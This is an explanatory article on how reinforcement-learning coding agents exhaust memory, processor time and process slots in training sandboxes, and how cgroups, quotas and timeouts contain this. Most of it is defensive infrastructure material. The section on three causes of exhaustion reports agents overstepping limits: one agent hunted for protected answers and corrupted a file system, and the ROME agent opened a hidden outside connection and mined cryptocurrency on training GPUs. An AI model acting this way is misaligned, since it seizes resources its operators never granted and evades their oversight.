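# Resource exhaustion by reinforcement learning agents: how their actions use up memory, processor time and disk, and how training environments guard against it

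## How an agent in training comes to run commands on a real machine

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring procedure turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and a training program adjusts the model so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. For decades the actions were mostly moves in games or motions of simulated robots. Developers now apply the same method to large language models that work as agents on real computers, where they read files, run programs and edit code. Resource exhaustion occurs when a command needs more memory, processor time or disk than the computer can provide. It can kill the command's process, spoil the agent's attempt at the task, or stop unrelated work on the same machine. During training it does further harm, because the training program uses the outcome of each attempt to adjust the model.

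### The training loop

The agent, also called the policy, is the model in training. The environment is everything it acts on and gets observations from, including the machine that runs its commands. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its agents on a platform called DSec, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the training loop into three stages. In the rollout stage, the current model reads files, issues commands and observes the results until the attempt ends. (One complete attempt is also called a "rollout" or "trajectory".) The training framework then computes a reward from signals such as exit codes, printed output or the share of tests that pass. Finally, the learning algorithm updates the model's parameters from the collected rollouts and rewards, usually by comparing attempts at the same task. The updated model goes back to the servers that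 generate the agent's actions, and the next round starts.

In practice the stages overlap. Rollouts take far longer than updates. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the agent model ROME, attributes roughly 70 percent of the total overhead to rollouts, based on earlier measurements. Training systems therefore keep many rollouts in progress and update the model from whichever have finished.

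The model and its commands normally run on different machines. At DeepSeek, the training code runs on trusted GPU servers, the commands run on a separate fleet of CPU machines, and the two sides communicate through a single gateway. In this setup, a runaway command threatens the CPU fleet first and the training GPUs only indirectly.

### One coding rollout, from tool call to output

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's sandbox service handles a coding task. The task consists of an issue to resolve, a repository at a particular commit, a disk image with the right software, and tests. A worker program takes the task and requests a sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which the commands of one rollout run. The request sets limits on the resources the sandbox may use. Amazon's coding sandboxes usually get two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory.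 A sample request for DeepSeek's platform asks for four cores and 4,096 MB of memory, and tells the platform to stop the sandbox after 300 idle seconds.

The agent produces only text, so to run the tests it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The shell tool in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) has one parameter, a string containing the command. The session persists between calls, the agent may continue or interrupt a command after ten seconds, and the tool cuts off output beyond a maximum length.

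A program called the harness passes the agent's tool calls to the machine and returns the output. As *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the harness parses the request, starts a subprocess inside the sandbox, collects the result and gives it to the model for the next step. Amazon's version sends the command to a small daemon in the sandbox that keeps a bash shell open. If the command is `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, bash starts it as an ordinary Linux process that requests memory from the kernel, uses processor time, writes files and starts child processes. When it ends, the agent receives the printed text and the exit status, but it doesn't learn how much memory the tests used unless it ran another command to find out.

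After the agent stops, the training program extracts the agent's changes as a patch and applies it in a second sandbox made from the same image. The tests run there and produce the reward, and the training program then releases both sandboxes.

Files and background processes survive from one call to the next, so whatever an early command leaves behind still takes up memory or disk space when a later one runs. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, the sandbox spent 74 to 91 percent of its lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action, and it kept its allocation throughout. Amazon's system runs the harness outside the sandbox, whereas *LEGO-RL* (2026) runs an unmodified coding harness inside it. A harness inside the sandbox draws on the same memory as the agent's commands, so a shortage there can end the whole rollout and not just the command that caused it. Zheng and colleagues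 measured steady memory use of about 185 MB for one such harness.

### Why a shell is not like a game

A game's designers decide in advance what an agent can do. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) includes grid labyrinths and visual puzzles alongside Terminal-Bench, a suite of practical command-line tasks. The environments accept actions in a fixed format, reject invalid requests and return an observation. In a labyrinth, an agent can try any sequence of moves and at worst lose the game. In the command-line tasks, it works with real files and programs, and processes can keep running between its actions, so the machine may change while the agent does nothing.

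Game simulators sometimes cause problems on the machines that run them. *AgentBay* (2025) notes that thousands of trials in Minecraft or StarCraft II can cause crashes, memory leaks and GPU driver problems. These are mostly faults in the simulator, and no ordinary move in either game directly tells the machine to allocate a hundred gigabytes of memory.

The American developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), calls the shell tool the dominant way to give a text-only model autonomous control of a computer. The tool is attractive because it can be used for software engineering, system administration and scientific computing. That generality also means there is no fixed list of allowed commands, and one short line can request a hundred gigabytes. Reinforcement learning depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict, and in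 a shell some of those actions do damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 real software issues. The training logs showed that the agent had attempted `chattr`, a command that can lock files against any change, and the paper concludes that the agent's commands should be filtered.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes such a filter, which rejects commands that match patterns for recursive deletion or for a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. A separate watchdog terminates whatever is still running when the time limit expires. But pattern filters catch only the commands their designers anticipated, and harmful commands often look harmless. Huang and colleagues report an agent that ran `grep`, a common text-search tool, on the entire file tree. The search reached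 a special file through which the kernel exposes its own memory records, and reading it triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

### What can run out, and at which layer

Six resources recur in accounts of these systems. Memory holds the working data of running processes, and a compiler or a test suite can need gigabytes of it. An endless loop consumes processor time. Process slots are limited because the kernel numbers every process from a finite supply, which a fork bomb can use up. Installed packages, build products and temporary files take up disk space. Output volume, the amount of text that a command prints, is counted separately from disk space because the platform often stores that text outside the sandbox's file system. GPU time matters for tasks that compile or benchmark GPU code, and wherever agents can reach the accelerators used for training.

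Processor time becomes available again as soon as a process stops, but disk space stays occupied until somebody deletes the files. Memory stays occupied for as long as a process holds it, even if the process is idle.

Each process runs in a sandbox, each sandbox shares a host (a physical machine, also called a node) with many others, and each host belongs to a cluster. Linux can measure and limit what a group of processes uses through a mechanism called a cgroup, and a limit on a sandbox is meant to keep a shortage inside it. If the limit is missing or does not cover the resource that runs short, the shortage spreads to the host. A host can run out of one resource before another. One of Amazon's machine types has enough processors for 46 of the standard coding sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. The cluster also has shared resources that can run short, such as network addresses and the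 servers that approve new sandboxes.

A training platform can use up disk space without any action by the agent. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the platform's own downloads of large container images nearly filled the hosts' disks.

### Four kinds of sandbox

DeepSeek's platform offers four types of sandbox, which trade isolation against start-up time and overhead. The most important difference is whether a sandbox has its own kernel or shares one with other sandboxes.

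| Type | Kernel | Typical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable function-call container | Shared | Short, stateless jobs: judging a program, compiling, testing GPU code | Lowest; the platform creates containers in advance |
| Container | Shared | Software engineering on whole repositories, general tool use | Low; starts fast and packs densely |
| MicroVM (a minimal virtual machine) | Own | Security tasks, computer use | More memory, slower start |
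| Full virtual machine | Own | Android, commercial operating systems, graphics | Highest |

*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers that share a kernel also share its bugs. How far the damage spreads depends on which kernel they share. DeepSeek runs both of its container types inside virtual machines, so they share a virtual machine's kernel rather than the physical machine's. Amazon's containers share the node's own kernel with other workloads and run the agent's commands as the root user. Yan and colleagues expressly do not claim protection against a malicious neighbouring workload. Function-call containers carry an extra risk: successive tasks reuse them with only best-effort cleanup in between, so leftovers from one task can remain when the next one starts.

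Reflection has used two intermediate designs. It began with gVisor, which intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles them in a substitute kernel running as an ordinary program. As tasks grew more sophisticated, a growing share of them ran into incompatibilities between gVisor and real Linux, so the company moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which run each container inside a lightweight virtual machine.

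All of this still runs on physical hardware with limited resources. A microVM has its own table of process numbers, so a fork bomb inside it exhausts that table but not the host's. However, the microVM's memory comes out of the host's memory, and its files take up space on a physical disk.

### How many run at once

One unit of DeepSeek's platform has nearly 160 CPU machines, with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory in total. On a typical day it serves about 3 million sandboxes, with up to about 380,000 running at once. At that peak, an even split would give each sandbox about 660 MB of memory and less than a tenth of a core, far less than the 4,096 MB and four cores in the sample request. Operators can promise more than the machines hold only because most sandboxes use little of what they request.

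Other systems are smaller. Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, and later ran 11,858 very small sandboxes at once. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of 10,000 parallel sandboxes for agents that operate phones and desktops. At such volumes, even rare events happen regularly. A mistake that affected one sandbox in 100,000 would occur about thirty times a day on DeepSeek's unit.

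### Three causes of exhaustion

Sometimes legitimate work is too big for the sandbox. Zheng and colleagues ran coding agents on 144 software tasks with no memory limit, using models that had finished training. On one task, in a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. DeepSeek's sample limit of 4,096 MB would have left only 36 MB to spare, and a limit near the average would have killed a reasonable command. The same problem occurs in training. Undersized sandboxes were among the defects Reflection found when it put its first synthetic tasks through rollouts and training.

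Other cases are mistakes. An agent on DeepSeek's platform ran `yes`, a utility that prints the same line until something stops it, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of output. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), an agent working on code-breaking puzzles tried to put every six-character ASCII string into one Python list, and the container crashed. The 95 printable characters alone give about 735 billion such strings, which would take more than four terabytes at one byte per character. As a rough test, a command is oversized work rather than a mistake if a somewhat larger machine would have let it finish. That is true of the imaging library, but `yes` would never finish on any machine, and the list of strings, though finite, is too large for a somewhat larger machine to help.

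The remaining cause is an agent using resources for a goal of its own. Huang and colleagues distinguish answer-seeking from ordinary execution mistakes, and one of their cases shows how answer-seeking can damage a shared resource. An agent looking for protected answers used a low-level operation that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. In the ROME case, the team matched the timestamps of firewall alerts from the training servers against its training records. It found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted GPU capacity to mining cryptocurrency. No task called for either. The team calls these acts instrumental side effects of optimisation, but mining contributed nothing to the tasks, and it is unclear what goal, if any, the mining served.

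The three causes can look identical if only the kernel's counters are checked, but they need different remedies. Raising the resource limit lets the oversized test suite finish. An endless loop would still reach the higher limit, only later, and an agent that mines cryptocurrency would have more resources for mining.

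## Memory: sudden peaks, kernel kills and soft limits

The Linux kernel handles an oversized test suite the same way as a list that grows without limit. It counts the memory each one uses, slows the processes down past one threshold and starts killing them at another. How much of the rollout survives depends on which process the kernel kills, and that depends partly on settings that a platform upgrade can change unintentionally.

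### From allocation to kill

The kernel allocates memory in small blocks called pages and charges each page to a cgroup. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, a cgroup's total includes programs' working data, cached file contents, network buffers, some of the kernel's own records, and files in tmpfs, a file system held in memory. A command that writes a huge file to tmpfs can therefore fill a sandbox's memory even when no process in it appears to use much.

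The settings `memory.high` and `memory.max` place a soft limit and a hard limit on the total. Neither is set by default. For example, a sandbox might have a soft limit of 3 GB and a hard limit of 4 GB when the agent starts a test suite that needs 5 GB.

The suite's memory use can grow freely up to 3 GB. Past that, the kernel slows the suite's processes and makes them reclaim memory. They drop cached file data, which can be reread from disk, and move working data to swap, a reserved area of the disk, if the machine has one. Passing the soft limit never triggers a kill, and in extreme conditions usage can keep climbing beyond it. The documentation recommends the soft limit for setups in which another program watches the cgroup and relieves the memory pressure.

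At 4 GB the kernel tries again to reclaim memory. If it can't free enough, its out-of-memory killer terminates a process inside the sandbox. The program usually gets no error it could handle first, because the kernel either grants an ordinary request for a page or kills a process. A Python test suite is therefore more likely to be killed mid-run than to raise a `MemoryError`.

Google Cloud describes in its guide to out-of-memory events how the kernel scores processes to choose which one to kill. When a whole machine runs short of memory, the kernel usually kills a short-lived process that uses a lot of it. In a sandbox, a test run fits that description much better than a 185 MB harness does. When a sandbox exceeds its own limit, the kernel kills only processes inside that sandbox. But if the limit is missing, or if several sandboxes peak at once on an overcommitted host, the whole machine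 can run out of memory, and the kernel may then kill any process on it.

### One process, the whole group or the harness

If the kernel kills only `pytest`, the shell survives and returns exit status 137, the usual sign of a forced kill. The agent loses that one command but keeps its files, shell session and background processes, and it can then run fewer tests at a time.

A kill inside a larger job can be harder to notice. If the kernel terminates one worker of a parallel test run, the main process may carry on and report some failed tests. An agent that sees these failures may start repairing code that was correct. Google Cloud calls such kills "invisible" because Kubernetes, the software that supervises the containers, mainly monitors each container's main process.

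The kernel can also kill a whole cgroup at once. The setting for this, `memory.oom.group`, is off by default in Linux, but Kubernetes has turned it on since version 1.28 on machines that use cgroup v2. Komatsu (2025), in *Solving Out-Of-Memory Issues in Kubernetes with cgroup v2*, compared the two settings using a 128 MB cgroup and a stress-testing program whose two workers each tried to take 200 MB. With the setting off, the kernel kept killing one worker at a time and the program kept restarting it until Komatsu stopped the test. With the setting on, the kernel killed both workers and the shell that had launched them in a single event.

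Komatsu works at Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, where the change broke jobs that had succeeded before. One job computed a series of entries whose memory needs were unknown in advance, and moved on to another entry if a child process died. Another ran a build with 20 parallel processes and fell back to 10 if that failed. Both needed the parent process to keep running after a child process died. Kubernetes 1.32 added an option, `singleProcessOOMKill`, that restores the old behaviour.

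Operators can get the new behaviour without choosing it. 2i2c's *Fixing out-of-memory behaviour in recent Kubernetes deployments* describes a routine upgrade that included a new machine image, which switched the hosts to the second version of cgroups. Running out of memory in a notebook had previously killed one process, which then restarted, but after the upgrade it killed every process in the researcher's container. Coding agents often try a heavy command first and a lighter one if it fails, so a similar upgrade could end rollouts that would previously have continued, even though neither the agent nor the task had changed.

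The most work is lost when the harness is killed, because a harness inside the sandbox may hold the whole conversation with the model in its own memory. Zheng and colleagues measured average run times of 5 to 11 minutes, depending on the model, and a kill near the end destroys nearly all of that work. Restarting does not recreate it, since their three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different code changes.

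If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in Amazon's service, the conversation survives even a group kill. But the kill ends the shell and its background processes, so the platform must start new ones or end the rollout. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, setting its `oom_score_adj` value to −1000 makes Linux exempt it from out-of-memory kills, including group kills.

### How much memory coding agents use

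To choose limits, an operator needs to know what normal work requires. The most detailed measurements come from Zheng and colleagues, who ran the coding agent Claude Code on real GitHub issues. They did 144 runs: 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a local GPU, and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran in Anthropic's cloud. Each run had its own container on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. The researchers recorded processor and memory use every second, and when each tool call started and ended.

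Tool calls caused bursts above the harness's steady 185 MB or so, typically raising memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB for one or two seconds. Peak use over a whole run ranged from 197 MB on the lightest task to about 4 GB on the heaviest. Memory use changed by as much as 3 GB in a second. Because the bursts were about as short as the sampling interval, some true peaks were probably higher than recorded.

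Haiku's tool calls took up 28.5 percent of the sampled time but accounted for 98.5 percent of the memory bursts above 300 MB. GLM's bursts were less concentrated, with 67.3 percent occurring during tool calls, which took up 35.8 percent of the time. Memory use depended more on what a command did than on which tool ran it. Test runs with Haiku added 518 MB at the 95th percentile, and package installs added about 233 MB. Git commands averaged 13.5 MB and file searches 4.5 MB, although the agent ran all of these through the same shell tool.

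The widely quoted peak-to-average ratio of 15.4 comes from one run, a medical imaging task that averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller peaks on three coding benchmarks. Average use was between 2 and 73 MB and peaks were between 9 and 156 MB, or two to four times the average. These figures cover only the container in which commands ran, because the harness was kept in a separate one. The ratios are more likely lower because Choi and colleagues report averages over whole benchmarks, whereas 15.4 is the most extreme case in its data set. Leaving out the harness doesn't explain the difference, since subtracting its 185 MB from both figures for the imaging task would raise that ratio to nearly 50.

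Both studies used models that had finished training. *VenusRL* (2026) covers training itself, describing a reinforcement learning system and a trace from its production use. Between two checks by the memory controller, fewer than 0.5 percent of the sandboxes on a machine had a burst in memory use at the same time, and each burst added at most about 100 MiB. Most bursts came from packages that agents installed while working. Out-of-memory events were close to zero with an admission threshold tuned to each workload. Together, the measurements suggest that most commands need little memory and that a few tasks, mainly in scientific computing, need many times more than the rest.

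### Memory that stays after repeated test runs

Agents often rerun the same tests while they repair a program. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry loop whenever an agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Such loops appeared in 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs. The longest had 56 repetitions, and retries took up 20.5 percent of GLM's execution time. Memory accumulated across the repetitions, and up to 502 MB remained unreleased. The fifth test run may therefore exceed a memory limit that was adequate for the first, and be killed.

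The danger depends on what those 502 MB consist of, and Zheng and colleagues do not break the figure down. The kernel frees a process's working data when the process exits, so the remaining memory must be in processes that are still running, the harness, tmpfs files or cached file data. Clean cached data is fairly harmless because the kernel can drop it before it has to kill a process. A leftover test server is worse because its memory stays occupied until something stops the server.

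Memory can also stay in use after a burst when there is no retry loop. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, profiled a different coding agent and found that after a burst of 469 MB, roughly 150 MB stayed in memory while the agent waited for the model's next response. Their system frees such memory by shutting down idle sandboxes, which it rebuilds later, but only if no process running in them is still needed.

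### Why no fixed limit fits

The dilemma is most severe in the imaging task. If the operator reserves enough memory for the peak, about 93 percent of it goes unused on average, because the peak lasts for less than 2 percent of the running time. If the operator sets the hard limit at the average instead, the kernel kills the first serious test run, and possibly the harness too.

A high memory limit leaves memory idle only if the platform reserves that memory for each sandbox. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a 128 GB machine has room for only 32 to 64 sandboxes if each reserves its peak of 2 to 4 GB, while processor use would stay below 36 percent. Choi and colleagues point out that these numbers are extrapolated from single runs, not measured with that many agents running together. An operator who combines a high limit with a small reservation avoids the idle memory, but risks several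 sandboxes reaching their peaks at the same time.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a soft limit on the whole sandbox doesn't resolve the dilemma either, because a single threshold cannot both allow 518 MB for a test run and limit a Git command to 13.5 MB. If the harness is in the same cgroup, the kernel may also reclaim the harness's memory, which slows the program that reads the model's responses.

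Setting a memory limit for each run in advance requires a forecast of how much it will use. Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory had almost no correlation with the amount of text the model produced (−0.14 for Haiku) or with the number of conversation rounds. Their conclusion that demand is highly unpredictable is too strong when the predictor has the command as input. Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on the prompt, the upcoming action and the measured memory use of earlier actions. It caught 82.9 percent of the actions that went on to use more than 1,024 MiB, and 77.3 percent of its warnings were correct. A simpler predictor that assumed each action would need as much as the one before it caught only 48.8 percent. Zhang's predictor still misses about one heavy action in six, so runs still need a limit, which the predictor can help set.

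### A limit for each tool call

AgentCgroup, a controller that Zheng and colleagues built in response to their measurements, applies the memory limit to each command instead of the whole sandbox. A small wrapper intercepts each call to bash, creates a temporary cgroup for the command, records its peak memory and duration, and then removes the cgroup. The harness needs no changes. Because each command has its own cgroup, the controller can stop a command and everything it started without killing the agent or affecting the rest of the sandbox.

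When a command passes its soft limit, the controller delays further memory allocations. If memory pressure continues, it freezes the command, which suspends every process in its cgroup without ending them. It kills the command only as a last resort. The code that controls the delays runs inside the kernel as eBPF programs, small pieces of code that Linux can load without a restart.

Zheng and colleagues argue for kernel code because it reacts faster. An ordinary monitoring program needs tens of milliseconds to receive a warning, decide and change a limit, and they argue that by then the burst has passed or the kernel has already intervened. Their measurements don't quite support this, since the bursts lasted one to two seconds. An ordinary program does need spare memory to cover the delay, because a command using another 3 GB per second takes 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues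 keep a similar reserve of 256 MiB. Their controller decides outside the kernel every 100 milliseconds, and at its standard settings a test workload finished in 8 GB without an out-of-memory kill.

AgentCgroup also lets the agent and the controller exchange information, which an ordinary tool call does not. Before running a command, the agent can set an environment variable to declare high or low memory needs, and the wrapper translates the declaration into a soft limit. If the controller has to kill a command or cannot slow it enough, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output. The message gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller scope, such as fewer tests.

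If commands succeed more often when the agent declares high needs, reinforcement learning will favour declaring high needs for every command, since the design does not penalise overstatement. The hint will then no longer show which commands actually need more.

### The replay test

Zheng and colleagues tested the controller on a 16 GB machine by replaying recorded memory traces from two runs in three concurrent sessions, at 50 times the original speed. One session had high priority and a peak of 421 MB. The other two both replayed the second run, and each had a peak of 406 MB and a soft limit of 400 MB. If all three peaked together, they would need about 1,233 MB.

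In the harder test, the three traces had to share 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of the low-priority processes without the controller, but all three finished with it. The controller delayed the low-priority traces 239 times, and the high-priority one took 2.8 percent longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the controller cut the high-priority trace's 95th-percentile allocation latency from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

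The test shows that brief delays can get a few processes through a moderate memory shortage. The combined demand exceeded the available memory by only 12 percent, and none of the traces resembled the 4 GB imaging task. Replayed traces also cannot react, so the test provides no evidence on whether agents declare their needs accurately or use the feedback well. In their slides on the work, Zheng and colleagues list further limits, including that the agent and its tools shared one machine.

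The prototype also depends on patches that were not part of the standard kernel, which Zhu (2026) proposed in *mm: memcontrol*. The January version of the patches let a program set the delay for a cgroup that had passed its soft limit. By May, Zhu had replaced that function with one that can impose a delay at any allocation, and the series was still a request for comments. An operator who wants to use AgentCgroup would have to maintain a modified kernel and keep up with such redesigns.

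### What happened under heavier load

Two groups have since compared their own systems with AgentCgroup. Zhang and colleagues ran larger batches of agent tasks in a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup prevented out-of-memory crashes, but a batch of software tasks took 120.6 minutes, compared with 21.3 under TenonAgent. A batch of data-analysis tasks took 293.4 minutes with AgentCgroup, 43.4 with no resource control and 7.9 with TenonAgent, so on that batch AgentCgroup added far more time than it saved by preventing crashes and retries.

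Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the fixed soft limit of 400 MB that they applied to every task classed as light. When such a task needed more memory, the kernel kept evicting pages that the task immediately needed again, which is known as thrashing. Swap was off for these workloads, so the evicted pages were probably program code and file data that the machine then had to reread from disk. Raising the limit removed the stalls, but the crashes came back. This is strong evidence against a fixed soft limit. It is weaker evidence about the full AgentCgroup design, because Zhang and colleagues assigned tasks to the two classes from earlier profiles, while the original design sets a limit for each call based on what the agent declares.

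*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ported AgentCgroup's control loop to a much larger host, with 112 GiB of memory for sandboxes and 64 GB of swap. The loop caused no collapse there, but it brought little benefit. Its throughput stayed within 11 percent of a policy that starts new sandboxes whenever the host has measured capacity left and then leaves them alone. Depending on the workload, 52 to 84 percent of tool calls finished within 10 percent of their normal time. The rest ran noticeably slower, which matters when the agent's task is to measure how fast a program runs.

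Slowing a command limits how fast it takes more memory, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it doesn't free the memory the command already holds. Freezing a command doesn't free its memory either. Both methods help only if another process soon finishes and releases memory, as the short traces in the replay test did. If every sandbox on a host holds memory and waits for more, each command hangs until a time limit ends it, instead of being killed by the kernel.

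## Processor time and processes: endless loops, runaway process creation and timeouts

Commands also hang on machines with plenty of free memory. When memory runs short, the kernel kills a process, but when too many processes need the processor, it only gives each of them less time. A command that can never finish therefore runs until another program stops it. Agents produce such commands by writing endless loops, starting programs that wait for input, and creating processes without limit. Ordinary test runners and compilers can also overload a sandbox, because many of them start one worker for every core of the host even if the sandbox may use only a few.

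### Endless loops and processor quotas

Operators limit processor use with a quota, `cpu.max`. The Linux kernel documentation defines it as two numbers, the processor time a cgroup may use in each period and the length of that period, both in microseconds. NVIDIA's *Debugging OpenSandbox Sandboxes*, a guide for users of the company's training environments, gives the example `400000 100000`, which lets processes in the sandbox use 400,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of clock time, equal to four cores. Once they have used their allowance, they wait for the next period. The default is no maximum.

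A quota limits how fast a process computes but not how much it computes in total. An endless loop gets a new allowance ten times a second and can run for days. A single-threaded loop occupies only one core, so a four-core quota doesn't slow it down. The quota protects neighbouring sandboxes, but the agent still waits for a command that will never return.

### Commands that wait for input

A program that waits for a keypress uses almost no processor time, so a processor quota doesn't stop it and a processor monitor shows nothing unusual. For example, `npm init`, which sets up a JavaScript package, prompts for a name and a version and waits indefinitely if nobody answers. Tests can hang in the same way when they start a full-screen terminal program, a tool that watches files until it receives a signal, or a server that listens forever.

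Cloudflare's *Commands*, the documentation for its sandbox service, shows how to supply the answers to `npm init` in advance. This works only for questions that somebody has predicted. Some shell tools also let the agent interrupt a command after a few seconds, but the agent has to recognise that the program is waiting for input rather than working. Otherwise, the command keeps running and holding memory until a timeout stops it.

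### Processes that keep creating processes

If every copy of a program starts another copy, the number of processes doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds. A fork bomb is a program written to do this, but it can also happen by mistake, as when the research agent AI Scientist wrote a script that kept restarting itself. On Linux, the setting `pids.max` caps the number of processes in a cgroup, but there is no cap by default. Once a cgroup reaches its cap, attempts to create another process fail with the error `EAGAIN`, which programs usually print as "resource temporarily unavailable".

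The cap stops the growth but not the processes that already exist, which can keep retrying and using processor time. It also applies to everything else in the sandbox, so the agent's next `ls` fails because the shell cannot start a process for it. As a user's *Bug Report* about the ChatGPT app for macOS points out, `kill` still works in this state because it is built into the shell and needs no new process.

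A low cap on processes can break legitimate work because the kernel counts threads as well. A test run with 192 workers of 12 threads each would need a cap of at least 2,304.

According to the kernel documentation, a fork bomb is likely to run out of processes before it runs out of memory. Which runs out first depends on the process cap and the size of each process. In *Runaway child processes (`qoder` + `sh`) accumulate (~1000+) leading to system-wide OOM*, a user of the coding tool Qoder found 1,088 copies of the program, each paired with a shell. Together the copies used about 24 GB of memory, and the kernel killed unrelated desktop programs first. Each copy used only about 22 MB, so a check for unusually large processes would have missed the problem, but a process cap could have stopped it early. The fault was in a tool on the user's own computer, not in a command from an agent in training,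 but a harness with the same fault could exhaust a sandbox's memory in the same way.

A fork bomb is difficult to stop by killing its processes one at a time, because it creates new ones after the list of processes to kill has been made. Writing `1` to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in that cgroup and the cgroups below it, including processes that are just being created.

### 192 visible cores and a quota of four

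The quota does not change the number of cores reported to programs. On an ordinary Kubernetes machine, commands such as `nproc` report the host's cores, often 128 to 192, according to NVIDIA's *OpenSandbox Best Practices*. Test runners and build tools use that number to decide how many workers to start, as with `pytest -n auto`, `make -j$(nproc)` and older versions of the JavaScript test runner Jest.

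Suppose a test runner detects 192 cores in a sandbox with a quota of four, and starts one worker per core. If all 192 workers compute at once, they use up the allowance for each 100-millisecond period in about 2.1 milliseconds and wait for the remaining 97.9. Each worker gets one forty-eighth of a core on average. The sandbox still computes at the speed of four cores, so the complete suite need not take much longer. But a single test that needs two seconds on its own core can take 96, and may exceed a time limit written into the test, in which case the agent sees correct code fail.

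Memory is the more serious problem. Four workers could each use 4 GiB, but 192 workers have only about 85 MiB each. NVIDIA reports that either the kernel kills the sandbox's processes, or the sandbox stays just under its memory limit and runs ten times slower. The effect depends on the tools in each repository, so it looks random from outside.

Operators can detect the problem by measuring how long processes wait for their quota. NVIDIA calculates this waiting time as a share of waiting time plus processor time used, and treats a share above about 30 percent as a sign of severe slowing. In the example, the share would be close to 98 percent. NVIDIA advises reducing the number of workers before raising the quota.

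Two remedies correct the number of cores that programs see. Some clusters run LXCFS, which replaces the system files that list the host's cores with versions that match the sandbox's limit. Elsewhere, the platform can set environment variables such as `OMP_NUM_THREADS`, `GOMAXPROCS` and `PYTEST_XDIST_AUTO_NUM_WORKERS`. A function in NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.sandbox.utils* derives their values from the sandbox's processor limit, and sets none of them if there is no limit. Some programs ignore these variables, including plain `make`, older versions of Jest and the `multiprocessing` module in Python versions before 3.13. For those, the operator has to reduce the number of workers in the task's setup command or disk image.

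Correct core counts would not prevent most memory kills. NVIDIA attributes most of those on coding benchmarks to runaway code that the agent wrote, and recommends a two-minute limit on each command so that such code fails early. With 16 GiB of memory, the limit would stop a command before memory ran out only if its memory use grew by less than about 143 MB per second. At 3 GB per second, the fastest change in the measurements of coding agents described above, a command would fill 16 GiB in less than six seconds.

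### What a timeout has to kill

The agent's shell, the `pytest` run it starts and the workers that `pytest` starts form a process tree. If a timeout kills only the process at the top, the others can keep running. They become orphans, and Linux normally gives them a new parent, process 1 in the container.

In *fix(container): kill orphaned in-container process on execute() timeout*, the GitHub user kunchenguid traced a timeout failure in ProgramBench, an evaluation program from Meta's research group. At the time limit, Python killed the `docker exec` client on the host, but Docker did not pass the kill on to the container. The tests inside kept running, and the evaluation program then started a second copy. One task took about two hours in each run because both the first attempt and the retry reached the one-hour limit. Leftover processes kept competing for the processor for about 14 minutes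 after the timeout.

The proposed fix runs `kill -KILL -1` inside the container, which kills every process it has permission to signal except process 1. It runs the command twice, 0.2 seconds apart, to catch any that remain. This is safe in ProgramBench because every other process in the container belongs to the command that timed out. In a training sandbox, the same fix would also kill a database that the agent had started for its tests.

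Other platforms require the caller to stop the process. At Cloudflare, a timeout closes the connection but leaves the process running until the caller deletes the session or destroys the sandbox. Preview documentation for another Cloudflare interface describes two kinds of deadline, one that ends only the caller's wait and one that stops the process. Cloudflare's `killProcess` function signals a whole process group, so it reaches child processes too. A process can leave its group by starting its own session, as many background services do, but it normally stays in its cgroup, so AgentCgroup's separate cgroup for each command would still contain it. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's platform terminates a shell session's process tree when the session ends.

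A zombie, unlike an orphan, has finished running, but its parent has not yet collected its exit status. It uses no processor time and almost no memory, but it keeps its process number, so thousands of zombies can prevent new processes from starting. *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes a case of this. Killing a zombie has no effect. Its parent has to collect the status, or the parent has to exit so that process number 1 can collect it. Many containers stay alive by running `sleep` or `tail -f /dev/null` as process number 1, but neither program collects exit statuses, so these containers need a small supervising program as process number 1 instead.

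A command can also leave processes behind without timing out. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes logging processes that kept using the processor after `pytest` had apparently finished. This happened with three models from two companies, which suggests a fault in the tool rather than in the agents' commands.

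### Time limits for commands, rollouts and sandboxes

A command timeout lets the agent try something else when a command runs too long. *SandboxEnv*, the documentation for a sandbox class in the verifiers library, lists a default of 30 seconds, after which the agent receives an error message. Cloudflare and CoreWeave, another provider of sandboxes, apply no command timeout unless the caller sets one.

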